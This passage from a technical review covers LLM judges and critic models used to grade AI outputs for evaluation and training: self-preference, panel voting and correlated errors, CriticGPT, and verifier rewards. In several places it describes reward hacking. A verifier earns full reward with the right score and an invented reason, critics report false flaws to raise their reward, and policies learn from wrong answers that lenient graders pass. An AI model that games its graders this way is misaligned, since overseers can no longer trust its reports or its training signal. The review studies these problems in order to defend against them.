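Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.001 on this measure, close to the ideal of zero, but when one answer was clearly better, it picked that answer only 51% of the time. On the equal pairs, it almost always changed its choice when the order of the answers changed. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest self-preference, at 0.307, and also picked the clearly better answer most often, at 87%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it 84% of the time but scored −0.229, so it tended to mark its own work down.

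The measure's baseline counts each pair of other models' answers once in each direction, so it equals half the share of those pairs on which the judge is consistent. This corrects for judges that follow the order of the answers, but not for a judge's taste in answers, so one that prefers long answers and also writes them would appear to favour itself. The "equal" pairs are also uncertain because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on a typical answer, about twice the margin for equality.

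There is some evidence on how much a judge's accuracy and independence each matter. Kuai and colleagues combined three judges and found that giving more weight to the more accurate ones raised accuracy from 84.7% to 88.1%. When they also gave less weight to judges that shared errors with one another or with the model being graded, accuracy rose only to 88.2%. Independence seems to matter more in an experiment by Goel and colleagues, who trained larger models on labels written by smaller ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model gained more when the two made different mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy. But the smaller models supplied labels for the tasks, not grades.

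A developer can choose between two judges by having both grade a few hundred of the policy's own answers that already have trusted verdicts, then comparing their sound-pass rates, catch rates and J. Because these answers contain the policy's actual mistakes, a judge that shares the policy's blind spots will have a low catch rate, so the developer doesn't need to measure separately how closely each judge is related to the policy. The margin of error for a catch rate near 50% is about 10 points either way with 100 flawed answers and about 5 with 400.

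To find out why a judge misses flaws, the developer can test it on wrong answers from other models as well as its own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) does this for questions about medical images. Every answer in the test is wrong, so every pass is an error, and the judge isn't told which model wrote each answer. A regression separates three things: how readily the judge passes wrong answers in general, how easily each model's wrong answers get through, and how much more readily the judge passes its own. If most of the problem is general leniency, choosing a judge less closely related to the model it grades won't help much.

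*Chain-of-Models* (2026) concludes that the best model from another family to check a judge's verdicts depends on which irrelevant cues appear in the work. It tested nine models on four such cues, including false appeals to authority and to majority opinion, and none was at least 91% accurate on all four.

### When a model has to grade its own work

A developer may have only one possible judge because of cost, secrecy or the lack of a capable alternative. Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by changing the prompt. The judge chooses the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer with at least three of the five votes wins. Asking specific questions, such as which answer is more accurate, is meant to reduce the influence of a familiar style.

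In four models with high self-preference, the bias fell by an average of 31.5%. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, to about 0.09. The other three improved by an average of 10% to 19%, depending on how the paper averaged its results. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before deciding sometimes made the bias slightly worse. The five-part prompt also costs more to run. The researchers say, without giving figures, that the judges remained about as good at recognising clearly better answers. The answers in each pair differed by at least 2.5 points, so the check could miss a decline in the judges' ability to spot smaller flaws.

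Developers can also correct the scores afterwards. Li, Sun and colleagues tested this on human-labelled contests in which GPT-4 judged student models trained on outputs from its own model family. They measured bias as the share of a student's losses that GPT-4 scored as wins, minus the share of its wins that GPT-4 scored as losses. A correction estimated from separate examples reduced the bias from 17.8 to 7.3, while paraphrasing the answers raised it slightly, to 18.7. This measure can also fall when the second error rate rises, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes overall.

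Developers could also train the judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* proposes a training method to make judges less biased, but self-preference isn't among the twelve biases it covers. To address self-preference, a developer could train a judge on its own earlier answers, each paired with a trusted verdict. The training set would need plenty of sound answers as well as flawed ones, or the judge could learn to reject whatever looks like its own work.

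With access to the model's weights, it is also possible to intervene in the judge's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, recorded activations while judges graded the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. From the differences, they estimated a direction associated with each cue. They then changed the activations at one layer while the judge was grading:

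new activation = old activation + strength × bias direction

Applying the direction with a positive strength made the judge score a clean answer as if the cue were there, and a negative strength brought the score of an answer with the cue close to normal. Random changes of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect, which is good evidence that the direction influences the score. The correction kept at least 80% of its effect on data not used to find the direction.

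Xu and colleagues present changing a judge's activations as a way to study bias, not as a remedy, and their results don't show that it can reduce leniency. They tested the correction on three cues that lower scores, so removing the bias made the judge more generous. None of the seven biases they studied was self-preference. The correction also needs a separate direction and strength for each bias, and the researchers accepted settings at which up to 7% of the judge's outputs were invalid. They didn't report whether the judge became better or worse at telling sound work from flawed work.

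Of the favourable cues tested, only a statement that the answer had been carefully revised clearly raised scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, it added 0.41 to 1.15 points out of 10, depending on the benchmark. Deleting such a statement is much easier than correcting for it inside the model. Activations may be more useful for detecting bad grades than for correcting them. Given one answer whose score a cue would unfairly lower and one that would keep a fair score, a simple detector based on the bias directions could tell which was which 82% of the time on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. A similar detector for inflated scores could send doubtful grades to a second judge, but this one learned only from unfair penalties.

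## Panels of judges and how their votes are combined

A single judge, even one unrelated to the policy, can miss the same kind of flaw every time. A panel has several models grade the same work and combines their verdicts. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues proposed using panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), when most developers relied on one large judge such as GPT-4. Across six datasets, their panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge. It also showed less bias towards its members' own families and cost less than a seventh as much.

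Whether a panel also reduces leniency depends on the rule for combining the votes and on how often the judges make the same mistakes.

### Rules for combining verdicts

The simplest way to combine numerical scores is to average them. Suppose an answer deserves 5 out of 10 and three judges give it 6, 7 and 8. The panel's score is 7, which is two points too high. Averaging makes scores steadier because errors in opposite directions cancel, but it doesn't remove leniency the judges share.

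Panels that give pass-or-fail verdicts usually decide by majority vote, as Pombal and colleagues' committee did. The case for this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters decide independently, enlarging the panel makes the majority more accurate when each voter is right more than half of the time, and less accurate when each is right less than half of the time. A lenient judge is usually right about sound work and usually wrong about flawed work, so a majority of such judges passes even more of both than a single judge would.

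A minority veto rejects the work if a set number of judges reject it, even when most of the panel would pass it. The table applies these rules to nine judges who each pass 96% of sound work and reject 25% of flawed work. The calculation assumes that judges err independently of one another on both sound and flawed work.

| Rule | Sound-pass rate | Catch rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 96% | 25% | 0.21 |
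| Majority (five must reject) | almost 100% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Veto by two judges | 95% | 70% | 0.65 |
| Veto by one judge | 69% | 92% | 0.62 |

The majority vote is much worse than any single judge on the panel. On average, a flawed piece gets 2.25 rejections from the nine judges and a sound piece gets 0.36. A majority vote mostly fails to use this difference because five rejections are rare in either case, but a two-vote veto does use it. The veto makes the panel stricter than a majority vote does, and also much better at telling flawed work from sound work.

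Confidence weighting gives more influence to judges with higher confidence in their verdicts. This helps if the more confident judges are right more often, but it also gives more influence to a judge that confidently passes flawed work.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

Real judges often make the same mistakes, so a veto helps less in practice than in the table. Jain and colleagues measured how much it helps. They gave 14 models 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Each model corrected the programs and wrote feedback on specific lines. All 14 models then judged all the feedback, including their own, as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Between 86.5% and 95.4% of it was valid, and the rest gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

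The researchers wanted to estimate each model's share of valid feedback, so they compared methods by maximum error, the largest gap between the estimate and the human figure for any of the six models. The worst single judge had a maximum error of 17.6 percentage points. Most of the judges were lenient, but this one was too severe, rating only 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback as valid when the human figure was 92.8%.

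A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Its maximum error was initially 14.8 points, largely because 9.7% of the verdicts were unusable, for example because a judge had misquoted the feedback or given the wrong line number. Feedback needed eight "valid" votes to pass, so a missing vote had the same effect as a rejection. After the researchers matched up most of the misquoted feedback and standardised the labels, 3.5% of the verdicts were still missing, and the majority vote's maximum error fell to 4.8 points.

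A veto by four judges did better. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. Its maximum error was 2.8 points on the repaired data and 4.4 points on the unrepaired data. It was also less sensitive to missing verdicts, since it counts only rejections.

If 14 judges each passed 96% of sound work and caught 25% of flaws, and their errors were independent, a four-vote veto would catch about 48% of flaws and pass 99.8% of sound work. The real panel did worse on both counts because its members often failed on the same items. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, which no voting rule could therefore catch. If their errors had been independent, they would all have missed less than 2%.

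### Accurate totals from inaccurate verdicts

The veto missed more than two-thirds of the flaws, yet its estimates of the models' scores were close to the truth because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Suppose the panel judges 925 sound pieces of feedback and 75 flawed ones, roughly the real proportions. It rejects about 42 of the sound pieces and passes about 52 of the flawed ones. It therefore passes about 935 of the 1,000 pieces and estimates the sound share at 93.5%, when the true share is 92.5%.

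Better discrimination doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the share of feedback that is sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone had a J of about 0.37, compared with 0.26 for the four-vote veto, but it rejected so much sound feedback that it would estimate the sound share of the same 1,000 pieces at only 81%. A veto by any one of the 14 judges would also have a higher J than the four-vote veto, at around 0.3, but it would reject up to 42% of the sound feedback.

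The two kinds of error cancel only when nearly all of the work is sound. If half of it were flawed, the four-vote veto would pass about 82% of the work, overestimating the sound share by 32 points. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to choose the four-vote threshold. It gave the lowest error on these six models, so it may do less well on others.

This kind of accuracy can be enough for ranking models. If the panel's error rates are the same for every model, a better model gets a higher pass rate, although a true difference of 10 points appears as only 2.6 points. For training, the panel has to identify which answers are flawed, and the veto does this poorly. Of the 65 or so pieces it rejects in the example, about 42 are sound. Using it to filter training examples would lower the flawed share only from 7.5% to 5.5%.

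### Correcting the totals with regression

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can correct its pass rate by solving the pass-rate formula for the share of sound work:

share of sound work = (pass rate + catch rate − 1) / J

If a judge passes 96% of good outputs, fails 25% of bad ones, and passes 94.4% of a model's work overall, the corrected share of good outputs is (0.944 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.194 / 0.21, or about 92%. Dividing by a number as small as 0.21 magnifies errors, so a one-point error in the judge's pass rate changes the result by almost five points.

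Jain and colleagues' regression applies the same idea to all 14 judges at once. For each pairing of an author and a judge, the same formula predicts the pass rate from the author's share of sound work and the judge's two error rates. The 14 authors and 14 judges give 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns: one share of sound work for each author and two error rates for each judge. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the observed pass rates.

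High pass rates might mean that the authors are good or that the judges are lenient, and many combinations of the two fit the pass rates equally well. Without human labels, the regression's maximum error was 15.8 points. The researchers therefore added a penalty for departing from what the labelled data showed about the authors and judges. They gave the judges' catch rates ten times as much weight as their sound-pass rates. To score a new model, the developer has all the judges grade its work, adds the results to the data and runs the search again.

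With labels for one author, the regression was about as accurate as the best voting rule. With labels for five authors, its maximum error averaged 1.2 points. This isn't quite comparable with the veto's 2.8 points, because calibrating on five authors left only one for each test. The 1.2 is therefore the average of six separate errors, whereas the 2.8 is the largest of six. But the researchers also report that with four or more labelled authors, the regression had a lower maximum error than the best voting rule, even with the least helpful choice of authors.

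The method assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every author. This assumption could fail during training as the policy improves and its mistakes become harder to spot. The regression also corrects only the total, not individual verdicts, so it can help a developer estimate how good a policy has become but can't identify which answers were flawed for the policy to learn from.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

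Statisticians have a standard way to express how much information a panel loses when its members make the same mistakes:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. It is 0 when one judge's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 when the judges are always wrong together. The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of k independent judges has 1/k of the variance of a single judge, and correlation multiplies that by 1 + (k − 1)φ. The effective number is how many independent judges would give the same variance.

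Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would equal only about 2.6 effective judges.

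Kohli ran the same analysis on three other datasets and simulated how accurate a majority vote would be if the judges' errors were independent.

| Task | Majority of nine | Best member | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Relation between sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing between two hypotheses (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
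| Choosing the better of two answers (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel barely matched its best member on the first dataset and did worse on the other three. However, a developer needs labelled data to know which judge is best. On the first dataset, the average member was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel was still about 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly chosen judge. This helps reconcile the result with Verga and colleagues' more favourable one.

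Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it looked. When all nine gave the same answer on the first dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, as the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

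More sophisticated voting helped little. Kohli tried one method that gives more weight to accurate judges and another that estimates each judge's error rates without labels. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated panel of independent judges.

These were classification tasks, and judges grading essays or code may share more or fewer errors. Some counted errors may have been reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same label.

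In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim reported a higher effective number, 3.51, for ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.206. The ten judges were five small open models, each used with two prompts, and they were much less accurate than the best current models. On 400 pairs of answers, a majority of the ten chose the better answer only 60% of the time, with ties counted as wrong. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an effective number of 1.41 but was right 93% of the time. A high effective number is therefore no reason to prefer a panel of weak judges.

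Combining strong and weak judges gave mixed results. The effective number of judges in a panel of six frontier models and five open ones was 3.83. This panel was right on 91.5% of 400 pairs, slightly less often than a panel of three frontier judges. On 300 pairs about safety, it was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68% for the smaller panel.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) shows that adding many more judges doesn't help much. On the same kinds of language tasks that Kohli used, 32 judges had an effective number of only 2.0 to 2.2. Choosing the members more carefully did somewhat better. For panels of five or seven, the researchers started with the most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with judges that ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy but overlapped less with the rest of the panel. These replacements raised the panel's accuracy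 by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and finding them required labelled data.

On pass-or-fail grades, shared leniency alone can cause a low effective number. Suppose that 7.5% of the work graded by the nine judges in the first table is flawed. About 60% of each judge's errors then fall on that 7.5%, which is enough to produce a correlation of 0.41 and an effective number of about 2.1, even though the judges don't otherwise tend to miss the same flaws. A two-vote veto would still give them a J of 0.65. Developers should therefore calculate φ separately for sound and flawed work. Shared leniency doesn't explain Kohli's results, because the simulation used each judge's own error rates for each correct label.

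Correlated votes can also mislead developers who use a panel to compare models. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues found that treating the votes as independent sometimes made one set of answers look significantly better when a test that counted each pair once showed no significant difference. This happened in 28% of comparisons on one dataset.

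### Panels as the source of the reward

Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel to check a training judge, but a panel can also supply the reward. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each judge read the whole rubric for a question and gave the answer a single rating.

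Their method, RaRE, uses two judges and works as follows:

1. Each judge rates the answer from 1 to 5. The method also reads the probability that the judge assigned to each of the five numbers, and uses these probabilities to calculate an expected rating and its variance.
2. The judge's confidence is 1 / (1 + variance), so a judge that puts all its probability on one number has a confidence of 1.
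3. The reward is the average of the two expected ratings, weighted by confidence and divided by 5.
4. If the expected ratings differ by more than a set amount, the method replaces the answer's reward with the average for the rest of its group. The answer's advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from it.

Suppose one judge rates an answer 4 with certainty, while the other gives equal probability to 2 and 4. The second judge has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. The weighted average is (4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5, or about 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5. In the medical runs the cut-off was 1.2 points, so this answer would count.

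The table gives the trained models' HealthBench scores as percentages. The untrained model scored 25.7%. GPT-4o-mini did the original grading, but it was also one of the training judges, so the researchers had an unrelated model, GLM-5.3-Flash, regrade some of the answers.

| Source of the reward | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 29.6 | 28.5 |
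| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average without disputed answers | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence without disputed answers (RaRE) | 36.4 | 35.5 |

The plain average did worse than DeepSeek alone, and confidence weighting alone didn't beat the best single judge. Only the panels that also dropped disputed answers scored higher than every judge used alone. When GLM did the grading, the full method kept its lead, but the plain average with disputed answers dropped fell below DeepSeek alone. The model trained on GPT-4o-mini's grades scored about three points lower under GLM, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini had overrated that model.

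Dropping disputed answers may have helped by removing many lenient grades. In additional runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the method dropped about a quarter of the answers. GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of these higher than DeepSeek had. In one case, the rubric required an answer to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The policy's answer argued the opposite, but GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Confidence weighting would do little to correct such a grade, because an expected rating of 4.99 out of 5 means the judge put almost all its probability on a 5.

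But dropping an answer doesn't teach the policy that the answer was wrong, and it doesn't address flaws that both judges miss. A developer who trusted the stricter judge could instead use the lower of the two ratings. This would penalise the bone-marrow answer, but it would also give a low reward to sound answers that the stricter judge had wrongly marked down.

The size of RaRE's benefit is uncertain. The medical results appear to come from one training run per setting. Lowering the cut-off from 1.2 points to 1.0 reduced the validation score from 36.5 to 23.5, below the 33.1 reached without dropping any answers. Such a large change from a small adjustment suggests that chance differences between runs may matter a great deal. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the researchers trained each model five times. RaRE averaged 41.2% and the best single judge averaged 40.6%,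 a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

RaRE's two judges cost $4.46 for a training run, while GPT-4o as a single judge cost $18.42 and led to a lower medical score.

### Debate between judges

Judges can also discuss the work before reaching a verdict, in the hope that one will point out a mistake the other has missed. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a common form of debate in which one model scores two answers and a critic responds. The prompt encourages the critic to disagree. The first model can then keep or change its scores, and its verdict after the last round is final.

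The researchers measured bias by changing the prompt and checking how often the verdict stayed the same. They swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one, added a claim that most people preferred one, or asked the judge to reason through the task first. The table shows the results when a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, debated a copy of itself about answers from MT-Bench.

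| Change to the prompt | Same verdict before debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 77.2% | 69.6% | 70.2% |
| Longer second answer | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Claimed majority opinion | 72.8% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| Reasoning first | 79.5% | 72.3% | 72.9% |

Most of the decline came in the first round, and further discussion didn't reverse it. Using a different model as the critic could make the decline worse. After one round with DeepSeek-V3 as the critic, the judge gave the same verdict only 59.4% of the time when the order changed.

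Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their measure would also fall if debate made the verdicts more random, which could easily happen when the critic is encouraged to disagree. Either way, the verdicts became less reliable. The experiment doesn't show whether debate makes judges more lenient, because the judges chose between two answers and the researchers didn't measure how often the judges passed flawed work.

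Another arrangement, in which several judges gave separate verdicts and a meta-judge model read them all, worked better. Bias was lower than with a single judge when the meta-judge wrote its own verdict after reading the others, but about the same when it only picked the best one. The meta-judge can weigh the judges' reasons as well as count their votes, and no judge has to defend or revise its verdict in response to a critic.

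## Critic models trained to find flaws

A critic has to name a specific flaw and show where it is, so that someone else can check whether the flaw is real, whereas a judge can pass or reject work without giving a reason, or with a reason too vague to test.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example from CriticGPT, a critic model built at OpenAI. A user wanted a function that opens only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program tested whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that line and wrote that a folder with a similar name would also pass. Anyone can check this by trying to open a file in "/safedir-old", whereas a score of 6 out of 10 would not have given them a specific claim to test.

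A critique can also mention the right part of the work and still miss the flaw. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests models on deliberately altered research designs, therefore counts a flaw as found only if the critique identifies the altered element, what is wrong with its new state and why that causes a problem. A critique doesn't count if its recommended fix would recreate the flaw.

Verifying a reported flaw is usually easier than assessing the whole work, but only if the work contains something specific for the critic to point to. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 geometry problems and proposed answers without the reasoning behind them, so the model effectively had to solve each problem again. About 22% of the answers it rejected with high confidence were correct.

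### The first critic models

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to imitate critiques written by people. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. People looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more when they could see the model's critiques. When the summaries were deliberately misleading, people who saw the critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often.

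Saunders and colleagues trained models on three separate tasks: deciding whether an answer had a flaw, describing a flaw, and deciding whether a description was valid and helpful. The separation mattered because the second task required a critique even when the answer was perfect. The researchers also compared how well models detected flawed answers with how well they explained the flaws. They found no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models, so a critic may leave out flaws that the same model could detect as a judge.

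### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT was a model of the GPT-4 family that reviewed code, mostly in Python. McAleese and colleagues trained it as follows:

1. Contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to add subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this.
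2. Models wrote critiques of the altered code. The contractor compared three of them with a fourth made from the bug description, and rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, or included trivial or imaginary ones. The contractor also gave an overall rating.
3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings.
4. They used PPO to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

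Inserting bugs made the critiques easier to rate, because contractors already knew of at least one problem that a good critique should mention. Contractors agreed with one another more often when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, and the researchers attribute this to less consistent ratings.

### Searching for longer critiques

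A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention a real bug, but also more likely to include a false alarm, meaning a flaw that isn't there. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search that ran after training. The search forces the critic to start a comment by quoting part of the code, then samples four ways to continue. It keeps the two critiques with the best reward-model scores, forces a new quotation onto the end of each, and samples four continuations of both. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of:

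reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a reward-model score of 1.5, while another quotes five and scores 0.9. With a length bonus of 0.1 per quoted passage, the shorter critique wins by 1.7 to 1.4. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one wins by 2.4 to 2.1. A developer can therefore make the critic more or less thorough by changing the bonus, without retraining the model. The researchers mostly used a setting that gave four quoted passages on average, but they did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

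### CriticGPT's results

CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT model told to write critiques both caught many more of the bugs inserted into code than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each task. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

The advantage was smaller for naturally occurring bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a human rater had already noticed. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The natural bugs were less severe than the inserted ones and easier for people to find. Without the search, CriticGPT could be less thorough on them than ordinary ChatGPT, partly because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

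The researchers also gave human reviewers CriticGPT's critique as a first draft. The reviewers often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of reviewers working alone. They contained fewer trivial or imaginary problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those of reviewers working alone.

McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the critic's effect on reviewers, because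 the critic had already picked out the suspicious answers in the first group, but it does show that a critic can find answers that people have graded too generously.

In CriticGPT's most worrying result, its critiques did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to programming competition problems. Contractors saw one solution that passed all the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each, and had to choose the correct one. The researchers had to sample from ChatGPT many times to find wrong solutions that could fool people, and the critic could not spot the bugs in the solutions that remained. Reinforcement learning creates a similar problem because it reinforces whichever wrong answers the grader passes.

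The study did not train a policy on grades produced with CriticGPT's help. The researchers assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but noted that a critic could also introduce consistent errors.

### Critics that invent flaws

If a critic is rewarded only for finding flaws, it does best to report as many as it can. In McAleese and colleagues' tests, the models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. *VeriPhy* (2026) shows that many extra claims can yield few extra real flaws. Its critic looks for physical errors in video clips and receives written lessons drawn from earlier clips. With eight lessons, its claims rose from 9.5 to 15.1 per clip, and the flaws it found rose from about 340 to 375 out of 502. With 33 lessons, it made 16.7 claims per clip and still found 375 flaws.

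Rewarding the critic for a correct score seems safer, but Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that this leaves a loophole. Their critic, which they call a verifier, reads a mathematical proof, lists its problems and then gives a score. A score of 1 means complete and rigorous, 0.5 means sound overall with minor errors or gaps, and 0 means fatally flawed. Mathematicians had scored the proofs used in training. The first version of the reward was:

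reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

The format term is 1 if the response contains the required parts and 0 otherwise. If a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case, a verifier that gives it 0.5 earns the full reward of 1 even if it never mentions the missing case and reports an error that doesn't exist.

The remedy was a second model, the meta-verifier, which reviews the verifier's critique. It assesses whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. To train it, experts rated a set of critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward then became:

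reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × quality of the critique

Because the terms are multiplied, the verifier in the example now earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives its critique a 0. It earns the full reward only if it gives the right score and a genuine reason.

The verifier's critiques became more trustworthy, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The average quality of the critiques, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but part of this improvement may come from the verifier learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier accepts.

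*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the same idea to images. The verifier can mark a flaw with a box instead of describing it in words, which gives the second check a more precise claim to test. Boxes led to substantially better results when the researchers also separated the rewards for the verdict and the explanation.

### Using the checked critic to train a proof writer

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier's score as the reward for a model that writes proofs. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. The researchers therefore had it follow each proof with a critique of its own work, and rewarded both:

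reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-critique score)

The self-critique score is high when the model predicts the verifier's score correctly and the meta-verifier accepts its reasons. A model that writes a worthless proof and admits it with good reasons gets a reward of 0.24, while one that claims the same proof is perfect gets 0. A perfect proof with an accurate self-critique gets 1, so the model still gets more reward for writing a good proof than for admitting a bad one.

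The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked the final proofs. For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, critiqued each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The paper doesn't report how the proof writer would have done without the meta-verifier, so its contribution to these results is unknown.

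### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to check university-level proofs, first with a reward for correct verdicts and then with one that also depended on whether the model's reasons matched an expert's. The table shows results on 94 proofs kept out of training, with J calculated from the published rates. The last three rows each add a further change to the second reward.

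| Version of the checker | Sound-pass rate | Catch rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 0.28 |
| Reward for verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 0.38 |
| More expert-labelled proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 0.37 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 0.58 |
| Rejection if any of eight passes rejects | 79.4% | 85.0% | 0.64 |

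Rewarding good reasons raised the share of flawed proofs the checker caught by about five percentage points without lowering the share of sound proofs it passed, so the checker became more accurate, not just stricter. But the test used so few proofs that, if about half were flawed, the gain amounts to only two or three more flawed proofs caught.

The next two changes had much larger effects. The additional labelled proofs were mostly flawed, and training on them made the checker reject more proofs, both sound and flawed. To restore the balance, Kong and colleagues had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, then added about 1,200 repaired proofs to the training data. The sound-pass rate rose by almost 25 points, and the catch rate fell by less than three. A critic apparently needs plenty of sound work in its training data, or it learns to reject too much.

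The last row uses a one-vote veto, with eight attempts by the same model in place of eight judges. The veto wrongly rejected two points more of the sound proofs and caught eight points more of the flawed ones. The finished checker did better than GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, which had a J of 0.43 on the same proofs. But the researchers claim only that the checker generalises to new proofs, rather than to new problems, so some of the problems may have appeared in its training.

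### Deployed code reviewers

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI later trained for everyday use. It can search the whole codebase and run programs, whereas CriticGPT saw only a short piece of code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had these abilities.

The team chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. It wants comments with a high value of:

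P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

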